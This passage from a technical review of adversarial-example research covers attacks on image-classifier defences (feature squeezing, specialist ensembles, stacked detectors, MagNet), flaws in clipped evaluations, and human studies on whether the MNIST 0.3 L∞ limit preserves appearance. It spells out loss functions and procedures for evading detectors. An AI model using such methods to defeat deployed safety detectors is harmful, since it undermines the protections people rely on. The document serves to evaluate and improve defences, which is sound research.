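Median smoothing hardly hindered the attack. The median of a window is the value of one of its pixels, so a gradient can flow back to that pixel, and the attackers added the filter to the network as another layer. With a 3 × 3 filter on MNIST, the attack needed an average distortion of 1.29, slightly less than the 1.38 it needed with no defence. With a 5 × 5 filter, it needed only 0.61, perhaps because such a large window removes part of the digit.

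Rounding is harder to attack because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. He and colleagues therefore ran the optimiser on the network without the rounding step. After each step they rounded the image and checked whether the network misclassified it. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. This procedure does not steer the optimiser towards images that stay misclassified after rounding, whereas BPDA does, because it computes the loss on the rounded image and uses a differentiable stand-in for rounding only to compute the gradient.

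The attacks in this table succeeded on every image. The figures are average L2 distortions.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 × 2 median smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, combined in a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The weak search may explain much of why one-bit rounding appears to almost triple the distortion an attacker needs on MNIST. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, ran a large set of attacks on a network trained on 1-bit images. Some of these attacks used gradients that treat the rounding step as if it left its input unchanged. They then reduced the distortion in each result by setting every pixel either to its original value or to exactly 0.5. For example, a black pixel raised to 0.8 can be lowered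 to 0.5 and still round to white, while one raised to 0.4 can return to 0 because it rounds to black anyway. The median L2 distortion was 0.9, compared with 1.1 for an ordinary network, so rounding gave no protection in L2 in this test. The networks and the averages differ from those of He and colleagues.

### The joint detector

He and colleagues attacked an early version of the detector. It ran the network on the original image, a rounded copy and a smoothed copy, and its score was the largest L1 distance between any two of the three predictions. They used a threshold of 0.3076, which had given Xu and colleagues their best accuracy on MNIST.

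The attackers designed the new loss to produce a wrong prediction while keeping the predictions close together and the change to the image small. The optimiser used gradients from the original and smoothed branches equally but none from the rounded branch, which the attackers used only for checking. They saved a candidate only if the network misclassified it and its score, computed with all three branches, was below 0.3076.

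This worked on every image in both datasets. The adversarial examples had an average score of 0.209 on MNIST and 0.168 on CIFAR-10. Unaltered CIFAR-10 images averaged 0.225, so the adversarial versions were, on average, less suspicious by the detector's score than the real photographs.

On CIFAR-10, beating the whole detector took 36% less distortion than beating rounding alone. In the slides for their talk, He and colleagues explain that the attacker need not fully fool the strongest component. Suppose the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.55 on the original image and 0.45 on the rounded one, with the right class taking the rest. The rounded image is classified correctly, but the distance between the two predictions is only 0.2, so the detector accepts the wrong label on the original. This can happen only when the wrong class leads by less than the threshold. Any accepted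 example with a larger lead is also misclassified after rounding, so a better search would have found it when attacking rounding alone. The figure of 0.945 for rounding may therefore be too high.

He et al. call the distortions on both datasets small. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where an L2 distortion of 0.601 typically changes each colour value by about 3 steps out of 255. On MNIST, a distortion of 4.76 is equivalent to changing 90 of the 784 pixels by half the range from black to white, which a viewer would notice.

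### Ensembles of specialists and unrelated detectors

The second defence He and colleagues attacked, by Abbasi and Gagné, combines one network trained on all ten digits with 20 specialists. For each digit, one specialist covers the classes most often confused with it and another covers the remaining classes. If every network that can predict a given class does so, the system uses only those networks for its answer. Otherwise it averages all 21, which lowers its confidence, and it can reject the input as adversarial.

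The attackers picked a random target class and summed the losses of all the networks able to predict it. They kept only examples that these networks classified with more confidence than they gave the average legitimate image. The attack succeeded on every image with an average distortion of 3.87, 6% more than the 3.65 needed to fool a single network with similar confidence. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at 81%, by comparing a distortion of 2.50 with what appears to be the 1.38 from the untargeted attack on an undefended network. Most of the ensemble's apparent benefit disappeared when He and colleagues compared attacks with the same goal and similar confidence.

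The third ensemble combined three detectors that were not designed to work together. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell adversarial images from legitimate ones. Metzen and colleagues trained a similar network that took the classifier's internal activations as input. Feinman and colleagues measured how far an image's activations in the last hidden layer were from those of legitimate images. The ensemble rejected an image if any of the three detectors flagged it.

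To attack it, He and colleagues turned the classifier and the detectors into one network with an extra class for "adversarial". Let F(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logits and D(x) the highest of the three detectors' outputs, where a positive value means an alarm. The logit of the extra class is

(D(x) + 1) · max over i of F(x)ᵢ

If the top logit is 8, the extra class gets a logit of 12 and wins when D is 0.5, but gets 4 and loses when D is −0.5. An ordinary C&W attack that avoids both the right class and the extra class then fools the classifier and all three detectors together. On CIFAR-10, the average distortion rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still too small to see.

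He and colleagues also made examples against one detector at a time and tried them on the other two:

| Made to fool | Also fools Gong | Also fools Metzen | Also fools Feinman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

Examples that beat either of the two stronger detectors nearly always also beat the weakest one, so adding the weakest helps the defender very little. He and colleagues suggest this overlap as one possible reason the ensemble failed. They conclude that combining weak defences does not automatically make a system more robust, which does not rule out a better combination. Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*, later argued that an ensemble of transformations can block attacks if its members are diverse enough.

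### The defenders' reply

Xu and colleagues answered with tests of their own, using code that He and colleagues had shared with them. They ran the attack against their final MNIST detector, which had a more accurate network and a threshold of 0.0029, about a hundredth of the earlier one. They left out CIFAR-10 because they had no suitable implementation of the non-local filter. The attack took about 20 seconds per image, some 60 times as long as plain C&W. These were the success rates:

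| Test | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack with no limit on distortion | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| The same changes, clipped to ε = 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random cut-off in the 1-bit filter, no limit | 17.0 ± 2.4% | 16.2 ± 2.6% | 7.6 ± 2.2% |
| Random cut-off, attack on three cut-offs at once, no limit | 46.5 ± 2.1% | 34.5 ± 3.5% | 28.5 ± 2.1% |

Xu and colleagues attributed the fall from 100% to 68% to the new network and the lower threshold. Their main objection was that even the 68% was weak evidence about robustness. The attack could change any pixel by any amount, and they pointed out that an attacker with no limit on distortion can always force a misclassification. Many of the attack's images looked obviously suspicious or were impossible to read. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.79 in the untargeted examples and nearly 0.9 in the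 targeted ones.

This is a good objection to the 100% success rate on MNIST, but it also undermines the defenders' own figures. The detector accepts about 96% of real digits, and an attacker with no limit on distortion could substitute one, so a 24% success rate means the optimiser is failing. Xu and colleagues had lowered the attack's target threshold to 0.0029 but kept its other settings, even though the lower threshold made the search much harder. Sharma and Chen's static attacks later did far better against the same detector at κ = 40, so the adaptive attack needed more tuning.

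Xu and colleagues proposed the random cut-off as a countermeasure. The filter draws the cut-off between black and white from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625, instead of fixing it at 0.5. An attack tuned to 0.5 may push pixels only just past that value. A black pixel raised to 0.52 falls back to black in about 37% of draws, while one raised to 0.65 does so in less than 1%.

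Attackers can therefore respond by pushing pixels further. Xu and colleagues simulated this with an attack that accounted for cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, a simple relative of EOT. It recovered much of the lost success, but randomness forced it to distort the images more. The average L2 distortion rose from 2.80 to 3.63 for untargeted examples and from 4.67 to 5.76 for those aimed at the least likely class. For the least likely class, the new attack did slightly better against the random filter (28.5%) than the original attack did against the fixed one (24%). The difference is small for 100 images, but it is another sign that the original search was weak.

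### Why clipping is not enough

For the second row of the table, Xu and colleagues ran the attack without enforcing a limit of 0.3, then cut every change larger than 0.3 down to 0.3 in the finished examples. The success rates of 1%, 0% and 0% are therefore weaker evidence for feature squeezing than they seem.

Suppose, for example, that an image has ten pixels and the correct class leads by 2.9 logits. Raising the first pixel by δ adds 4δ to the wrong class's score relative to the correct class, and raising any other pixel by δ adds δ. The attacker wants the wrong class to lead by 0.1, so the pixel changes must add 3 to its relative score.

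| Attack | First pixel | Each other pixel | L2 | Wrong class's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest L2, no limit per pixel | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| The same changes, clipped to 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.47 | −0.62 |
| Smallest L2 within 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| Every pixel at the limit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The unlimited attack relies on the first pixel because changing it raises the score with the least L2 change. Clipping removes more than a third of that pixel's change without adjusting the other pixels to compensate, so the attack fails. An attack kept within the limit from the start compensates with the other nine pixels and succeeds. A tester who only clipped the unlimited attack would report 0% success at ε = 0.3, when the true figure is 100%.

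Clipping weakens an attack even more when the defence includes a 1-bit filter. If the attack raises a black pixel to 0.55, the filter turns it white. Clipping the change to 0.3 makes the filter turn the pixel black, so the change has no effect on the rounded image. An attacker limited to changes of 0.3 from the start would concentrate on grey pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, because only those can cross the filter's cut-off of 0.5.

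A success rate at a given budget is therefore informative only if the tester reruns the attack under that budget. Sharma and Chen did so with I-FGSM, which clips after every step, so later steps can compensate by changing the remaining pixels. The clipped figures from Xu and colleagues are valid lower bounds on an attacker's success rate at 0.3, but a lower bound of 0% is not evidence of robustness.

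### Attacks optimised within 0.3

No later study appears to have tested the joint detector against an attack optimised within ε = 0.3. The closest tests used the 1-bit filter alone, as a correcting defence. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran BPDA for 100 steps at ε = 0.3 on MNIST. They approximated rounding with a smooth average of the permitted shades, weighted towards those nearest the pixel's value. Accuracy fell from 98.76% to 75.39% with the filter, while the same network without it fell to 0%. Schott and colleagues, using their full set of L∞ attacks at the same limit, reduced their 1-bit network's accuracy to 64%.

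The filter gives real protection at this budget, but less than Xu and colleagues' static test suggested, in which they measured 87.60% accuracy at ε = 0.4 on another network.

These results do not establish how the joint detector would perform. At a threshold of 0.0029, an image that passes must fool the network both before and after rounding, unless the wrong class leads by a tiny amount, so the best attack on the detector cannot succeed much more often than the best attack on the filter alone. But the published attacks on the filter may not be the best ones, and none of them had to get past median smoothing as well, so the detector's failure rate at 0.3 could be close to zero or well above a quarter.

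The protection depends on most MNIST pixels being too close to black or white for a change of 0.3 to alter their rounded value. The colour values in photographs are more evenly spread. Rounding to 3 bits creates seven boundaries between the permitted levels. If colour values were spread evenly over the 0–255 scale, about 11% would lie within 2 steps of a boundary, and an attacker could push each of these across and change its rounded value by 36 steps. When Chen, Wu and colleagues tested 3-bit rounding on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2 steps, the network kept only 9.12% accuracy, compared with 4.20% without rounding. Rounding to 5 bits gave 4.51%.

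### Raising κ or attacking the detector directly

An attacker can raise κ without knowing anything about the detector, but has to guess how large a margin is enough, and any excess adds unnecessary distortion. A detector-aware attack can stop as soon as the detector's score falls below the threshold. In principle, it never needs more distortion than raising κ does, because it can start from a successful high-κ image and reduce the changes as long as the result still passes the detector.

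The published figures do not show this advantage clearly. On MNIST, Sharma and Chen used the same network and threshold as Xu and colleagues did in their adaptive test. Taken at face value, the results favour EAD at κ = 20, which ignores the detector. It succeeded more often than the detector-aware attack in all three modes, with lower average L2 distortion in each (2.77 against 2.80 for untargeted attacks, 4.12 against 4.67 for the least likely class).

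However, the two averages cover different sets of examples. Xu and colleagues averaged over the examples that beat the detector, while Sharma and Chen's averages must also include examples that it caught. The success rates also differ, which distorts the comparison further. If four images need distortions of 2, 3, 4 and 5, an attack that beats all four averages 3.5, while a worse attack that beats only the first two averages 2.5. The tests also used different samples of 100 images, and the detector-aware attack was poorly tuned for the low threshold.

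The CIFAR-10 results suggest the opposite. He and colleagues succeeded on every image with an average L2 distortion of 0.601, while Sharma and Chen's C&W attack at κ = 30 succeeded on 78% with a larger distortion (0.712). But the detectors were different. The one He and colleagues attacked rounded to 3 bits, had no non-local filter and used a threshold of 0.3076, while the one Sharma and Chen attacked rounded to 5 bits, included the filter and used a threshold of 1.1402.

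A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same images, network and detector. For each image, it would record the smallest distortion at which each attack evades the detector, or a failure if there is none.

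## The 0.3 limit on MNIST: when a changed image still looks the same

Xu and colleagues discounted many of the images that beat their detector because some pixels had changed by more than 0.3. This L∞ limit became customary on MNIST after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to withstand changes of that size. Some researchers who attacked that network have since found images far outside the limit that they considered barely altered, while others have found images within it that people read as a different digit. Both findings matter for interpreting "visually similar" in Sharma and Chen's rule.

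### Where the limit came from

Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against its own current weights. For each training image x with label y, PGD looks for the change δ that raises the loss J the most within the budget. The training step then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the changed image. The goal is to

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

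With ε = 0.3, the network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. It kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack the researchers tried, which ran PGD for 100 steps from 20 random starting points. The same architecture with ordinary training fell to 6.4% under FGSM. They then invited others to break the network without changing any pixel by more than 0.3.

They wanted the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity, and left better measures of it to future research. They gave no reason in the main text for choosing 0.3.

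In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) argued for using L∞ on MNIST. He looked for the closest pairs of digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. One 7 and one 9 were only 3.21 apart in L2 and 19.9 apart in L1. Random noise of 0.3 on every pixel leaves a digit readable but moves it by 8.4 in L2 and 235 in L1, so the noisy 7 is farther from the original than the 9 is in both norms. L∞ gives the right order, with the noisy 7 at a distance of 0.3 and the 9 at 0.996. However, this comparison covers only real digits. An attacker can also create an image partway between two digits, which a person may already read as the second one.

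### What a change of 0.3 does

A change of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10. It can lighten a black background to 0.3 (dark grey) and dim a white stroke to 0.7, so the stroke and background still differ by at least 0.4. With a limit of 0.4, the difference can shrink to 0.2. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn the whole image a single shade of grey, which Mądry and colleagues point out would fool any classifier. A sensible limit must therefore be below 0.5, but we can't tell from this arithmetic how far below.

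The perturbation size at which the network fails also doesn't show when a changed image stops looking the same. The network's accuracy drops sharply just past 0.3, the limit used in training, and in tests for *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) it broke down above 0.4. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) retrained the network with limits from 0.1 to 1.0. Accuracy under attack was 91.14% at 0.3 but 11.35% at 0.4. They thought this drop was understandable because distortion of that size is clearly visible.

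The network's 11.35% accuracy at 0.4 is exactly the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so it had probably learned to answer "1" to everything. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar collapse in networks that were too small. Zhang and colleagues later built a network mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate at 0.4, a result that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined closely in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The collapse at 0.4 was therefore a failure of one training method and is not evidence about human vision.

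### Attacks from outside the limit

Sharma and Chen (2017) mainly aimed to attack Mądry's network without the 0.3 limit. They sampled 1,000 test digits and made adversarial versions against three undefended networks of the same architecture at once. They then tested these images on Mądry's network without using its weights or gradients. For C&W and EAD they raised κ, and for PGD they tried every budget from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The targeted attacks aimed at a random wrong digit. The distortions below are averages for the untargeted attacks.

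| Attack | Targeted success | Untargeted success | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, best budget | 68.5% | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.800 |
| C&W, κ = 10 | 1.1% | 4.9% | 23.23 | 1.702 | 0.424 |
| C&W, κ = 30 | 69.4% | 71.3% | 51.04 | 3.698 | 0.756 |
| C&W, κ = 50 | 92.9% | 99.1% | 78.65 | 5.598 | 0.937 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 27.4% | 39.9% | 19.19 | 2.636 | 0.800 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 85.8% | 94.5% | 34.28 | 4.192 | 0.971 |
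| EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 57.68 | 5.839 | 0.999 |

At κ = 70, targeted success fell again, to 67.2% for EAD and 34.8% for C&W.

EAD's largest change to a pixel averaged 0.8 or more at every setting, far above the 0.3 limit, but its total change (the L1 distortion) was small. An attacker who stays within the limit can still alter all 784 pixels, giving an L1 distortion of up to 235, whereas EAD at κ = 10 needed 19. Sharma and Chen observed that PGD's images at 0.3 rarely fooled the network but already had visible noise, while EAD's images showed little distortion. They concluded that L∞ alone is a poor measure of visual distortion and that the challenge's rule was unrealistic.

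They based this on their own judgement of sample digits. They compared EAD with PGD side by side at an L∞ distortion of 0.8, which would let PGD erase the digit completely. PGD is also a poor way to find the least altered adversarial image within 0.3, because it doesn't minimise the total change. The comparison shows that two images with the same L∞ distortion can look very different. It gives weaker support to the idea that an image at 0.8 can look better than the best adversarial image within 0.3.

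The sample images came from κ = 10, where 39.9% of the untargeted attacks succeeded. At κ = 50, nearly all of them succeeded, with an average L2 distortion of 5.8. By comparison, Goodfellow's 7 and 9 were 3.21 apart, and Mądry and colleagues remarked that PGD images at an L2 distance of 4.5 could confuse even a person. Some of the digits counted as successes at κ = 50 may therefore have become ambiguous or turned into another digit. The network's new answer may have been correct in those cases, but people would have to look at the images to tell.

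### Digits that change within the limit

Tramèr and colleagues studied the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. In what they call an invariance-based adversarial example, the digit that people see changes but the network keeps its old answer. If O(x) is the label that people give to an image, the altered image x′ satisfies

g(x′) = g(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

People must also recognise x′ as some digit, so an unreadable smudge does not count.

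Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into another class. A network trained to ignore every change up to a budget above ε*(x) will keep the old label on an image that now shows something else. If the budget is below ε*(x), larger changes that people would disregard may still fool the network. A budget could avoid both problems only if every image that keeps its label were closer to x than every image that loses it. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance measure with this property is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could label each new image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

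To make their examples, the researchers took 100 test digits and searched for the closest digit of another class to each one, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved each original towards its match as far as the limit allowed. This procedure does not use a network. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label.

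| Change | Digits that people read as a new digit |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| L0 (about 26 pixels on average), automatic | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

When a change within the 0.3 limit turned one digit into another, Mądry's network never gave the new label, while an undefended network did so 33% of the time. The network with a guarantee at 0.4 gave the original label to 96% of the automatically generated examples at that limit, but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade examples, about the same as guessing. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but it covers many images whose original label no longer applies.

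These figures imply a ceiling on the robust accuracy of a classifier that always agrees with people. The usual measure counts a digit as correct only if the network gives the original label to every image within the budget, so such a classifier would fail on each digit that can turn into another one. At 0.3 it could score at most about 79% (between about 70% and 86%, allowing for the small sample), while Mądry's network scored 89.3%. At 0.4 the digits altered by hand put the ceiling near 12%, far below the guaranteed 87%. A score above the ceiling means that the network is ignoring changes that people consider meaningful.

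The same problem can inflate an attack's success rate. If an attacker with a budget of 0.4 turns a 3 into a 5 and the network classifies it as a 5, an automatic test that compares the network's output with the original label counts the attack as a success.

Training with a smaller budget does not fully solve the problem. A network trained at 0.2 was already worse than an undefended one on the examples that changed within 0.3. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

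### Equal distances that look different

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 399 people to label images. Each participant saw only one kind: unaltered, adversarial but meant to look similar to the original, or adversarial and meant to mislead people too. The adversarial images had all been changed by about the same amount. For MNIST, the researchers made the misleading images by hand. For CIFAR-10, they steered the attacks towards high or low SSIM, a score of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. All the attacks targeted Mądry's networks. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

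| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Meant to look similar | Meant to mislead people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, L0 of 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Tramèr and colleagues still provide the best evidence about 0.3 itself, because Sharif and colleagues did not test L∞ changes on MNIST. But their results make it hard to defend any fixed budget as a measure of appearance, because changes within the same budget can leave an image recognisable or ruin it. A slight rotation or shift leaves a picture looking much the same, even though it changed some colour values by at least 0.87 in their examples.

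People also tolerate large changes to colour and texture. In a user study for *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), participants chose between original and adversarial images, and a score of 0.5 meant no preference. The score for an iterated gradient attack fell from 0.497 to 0.332 when its average L∞ distortion rose to about 0.35. The scores for two attacks that alter colours or textures fell much less as distortion grew, from 0.476 to 0.437 and from 0.433 to 0.406. These judgements, made by people other than the researchers, support Sharma and Chen's doubts about L∞.

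Their preference for sparse changes has less support. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) capped the largest pixel changes made by L1 attacks on ImageNet while keeping the total change about the same. The capped images were closer to the originals than the uncapped ones were, according to neural-network measures of perceptual distance. If people see them the same way, a few large changes are more noticeable than many moderate ones with the same L1 total, but the paper did not test this on people.

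### How small a change people notice

In recent studies, people noticed changes far smaller than 0.3. In a user study for *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), viewers compared original and altered photographs of faces. They did no better than chance at an L∞ budget of 4/255, were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255, and mostly saw the change at 16/255. Detection trials for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) likewise suggested that changes of 8/255 may be too noticeable for an attack to count as successful.

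Marks on paper ballots are closer to MNIST digits than faces are. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacks greyscale images of such marks and describes the changes as imperceptible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts inspected physical examples and chose 16/255 as an imperceptible level by majority vote. The judgements may differ because the experts looked at physical examples. The MNIST limit of 0.3 is nearly five times 16/255, so it can only mean that people still read the same digit, not that they fail to notice the change. For at least a fifth of digits, even the same reading is not guaranteed.

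How visible a change is depends on the attack's design as well as its budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with a budget of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. The participants had been told that only half the images were adversarial, but all 40 were. Because everyone had to pick exactly 20, the average had to be 50%, so these figures rank the attacks but don't show how often people would notice each one in normal use.

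Automatic measures of similarity cost less than human panels but do not replace them. Sharif and colleagues found that pictures of two different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, while one of the pictures scored only 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself. In the behavioural experiment for *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), pixel norms, SSIM and distances inside neural networks all failed to match the smallest changes people could notice. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) notes that quality measures can disagree on adversarial images and that attackers can optimise against them.

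Comparing an attack with familiar edits at least gives such scores a scale. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) does this with LPIPS, which measures the distance between a neural network's internal features for two images. Its attack at 8/255 had an average LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for light JPEG compression and 0.074 for a two-pixel crop. The paper calls the change small but does not claim it is invisible. In *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, average LPIPS rose from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.40 at 32/255.

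### Which limit to test at

Athalye and colleagues test each defence within the budget that its designers claim. If an attack succeeds within that budget, the claim is false, and the designers cannot object that the images are too distorted. By this standard, Sharma and Chen's 2017 attack does not refute the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues reported. Athalye and colleagues cite the attack as evidence that training only on L∞ changes gives limited robustness in other norms. But a true claim can still be of little use, as the guarantee at 0.4 shows. Designers can also choose a budget or norm that suits their defence, and an evaluator who keeps to it will not find out how the defence performs just outside it.

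Raising the attack strength until people object, as Sharma and Chen recommend, can expose such a choice. If the attack succeeds, the defence fails on images that people would still read correctly, whatever norm its designers had in mind. To show this, the evaluator needs evidence of how the images look and has to decide what "visually similar" means. If it means that people cannot tell the images apart, the limit for MNIST may be nearer 0.03 or 0.06 than 0.3, judging by the ballot studies. If it means that people still see the same digit, the limit depends on the digit and the type of change.

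Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether attackers need their images to resemble an original. They looked for a real product or service where an attack would have to be indistinguishable from an unaltered input and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match, for example, must keep the match watchable while evading a copyright filter, but viewers will put up with cropping or an added border. In other cases the attacker can create an input from scratch, as spammers do, so there is no original to resemble.

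One attack on Mądry's network followed the rule that an altered digit must still clearly be the same digit. It left the strokes and their immediate surroundings alone and changed the background freely, which reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. A second attack drew straight lines across digits at random, and for half of the digits the network made a mistake within six attempts. The background changes were so large in every Lp norm that an ε large enough to allow them would also allow images of other digits, so raising ε is a poor way to test for such attacks.

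This kind of test shows whether a defence would stop a particular attacker, which a claimed budget or perceptual limit cannot show. It does not refute a claim about small changes, and the result may not apply to attackers with other constraints. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that small budgets also make evaluation easier, because a researcher can assume that a small enough change preserves the original label and can score thousands of images automatically. They note that the norm-based test began as a toy problem, chosen because it was easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other settings, but that they had not yet done so.

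### A curve with a human check

An evaluator can answer several of these questions by running an attack at a range of budgets, optimising it afresh at each one, and showing the resulting images to people who have not seen the originals. The evaluator can then plot, for each budget, the share of images to which the network no longer assigns the original label and the share that people still read as the original. Suppose that at a budget of 0.4 the network's label changes on 80 of 100 digits, but people still see the original digit in only 50 of those 80. The attack has clearly succeeded on those 50. For the other 30, the evaluator has to check whether the network's new label matches what people now see.

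Readers can answer Athalye and colleagues' question by reading this plot at the claimed budget, and Sharma and Chen's by reading it at the largest budget where people still give the original label. A defender worried about a specific attacker can read it at whatever level of recognisability that attacker needs, and add tests for changes that no norm describes well, such as new backgrounds. Mądry's network looks strong at 0.3 and useless a little above 0.4, so a test at a single limit could support either verdict.

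Which images people should check depends on the claim. If the claim is that an attack works, they only need to see the images it produced. Robust accuracy is a claim about every image within the budget, so it also requires a search for images that change the true label, like the one Tramèr and colleagues made. In the CIFAR-10 study at an L∞ distortion of 0.1, a panel that saw only the images meant to look similar would have recorded 79% accuracy and missed the images that lowered it to 36%.

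Such checks are practical on simple images. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) had ten people label 500 altered digits and took the most common answer as the true label. That rule gives every image a label, even when the labellers are badly split. The 70% rule that Tramèr and colleagues used leaves some images unlabelled, so an evaluator should report the number of unlabelled images at each budget.

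## MagNet and local intrinsic dimensionality detectors under stronger attacks

A feature-squeezing detector compares predictions and doesn't measure how unusual the image is. Raising κ therefore kept improving Sharma and Chen's attack until nearly every image evaded detection. Other well-known detectors, such as MagNet and one based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), estimate how far an input lies from ordinary images, and a larger κ tends to increase that distance. Static attacks beat both, but often at a moderate κ.

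### How MagNet works

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, assumed that the natural images for a task lie near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. They trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on unaltered images only. Such a network should reproduce an ordinary digit closely and an unfamiliar image badly. MagNet's detector measures the reconstruction error

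E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output and p is 1 or 2. It rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. If the image passes, a component called the reformer replaces x with ae(x) and sends that to the classifier. The detector should stop images far from the manifold, while the reformer should correct those close to it.

On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen added two detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for x and ae(x), much as feature squeezing does. They noticed that a large logit lead makes the two sets of probabilities almost identical, so they divided the logits by a temperature T of 10 or 40 before the softmax. In the earlier two-class example, feature squeezing missed a fall in the wrong class's lead from 30 logits to 15. With T = 10, those leads become 3 and 1.5, and the wrong class's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.82, which the detector can detect.

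### The original tests

Meng and Chen counted a defence as successful if a detector rejected the adversarial example or the classifier labelled the reformed image correctly. On MNIST, MagNet succeeded more than 99% of the time against nine of ten attacks and 92% of the time against the L0 version of C&W. On CIFAR-10, its success rate ranged from 76.3% to 100%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

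Some of these attacks were very weak. The FGSM budgets on MNIST were 0.005 and 0.01, at most a thirtieth of the customary 0.3, and the undefended network still classified more than 90% of those images correctly. The C&W tests were more thorough, with κ running from 0 to 40 on MNIST and from 0 to 100 on CIFAR-10. MagNet's accuracy stayed above 99% on MNIST and above 80% on CIFAR-10 at every κ.

The CIFAR-10 curve dipped at intermediate values of κ because, as κ rose, the reformer stopped correcting images before the detectors began to reject them. Meng and Chen called this dip a window of opportunity for the attacker.

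Those attacks were static. When Meng and Chen attacked the reformer directly, accuracy fell to zero. They considered it very difficult to stop an attacker who knows every parameter, and proposed training eight autoencoders and picking one at random as the reformer. Images made against one autoencoder left accuracy above 90% with any of the other seven. Picking at random from all eight gave about 81%, as expected if the attacker guesses the right autoencoder one time in eight. The attack did not try to fool all eight together. It also used κ = 0, because they had removed the detectors to make the attack possible and thought a higher κ would then be unfair to MagNet.

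### An attack that takes MagNet into account

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked MagNet in this grey-box setting, where the attacker knows the classifier's weights and MagNet's design but not the autoencoders' weights. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and minimised

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ max( max over i ≠ t of Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ ) + d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

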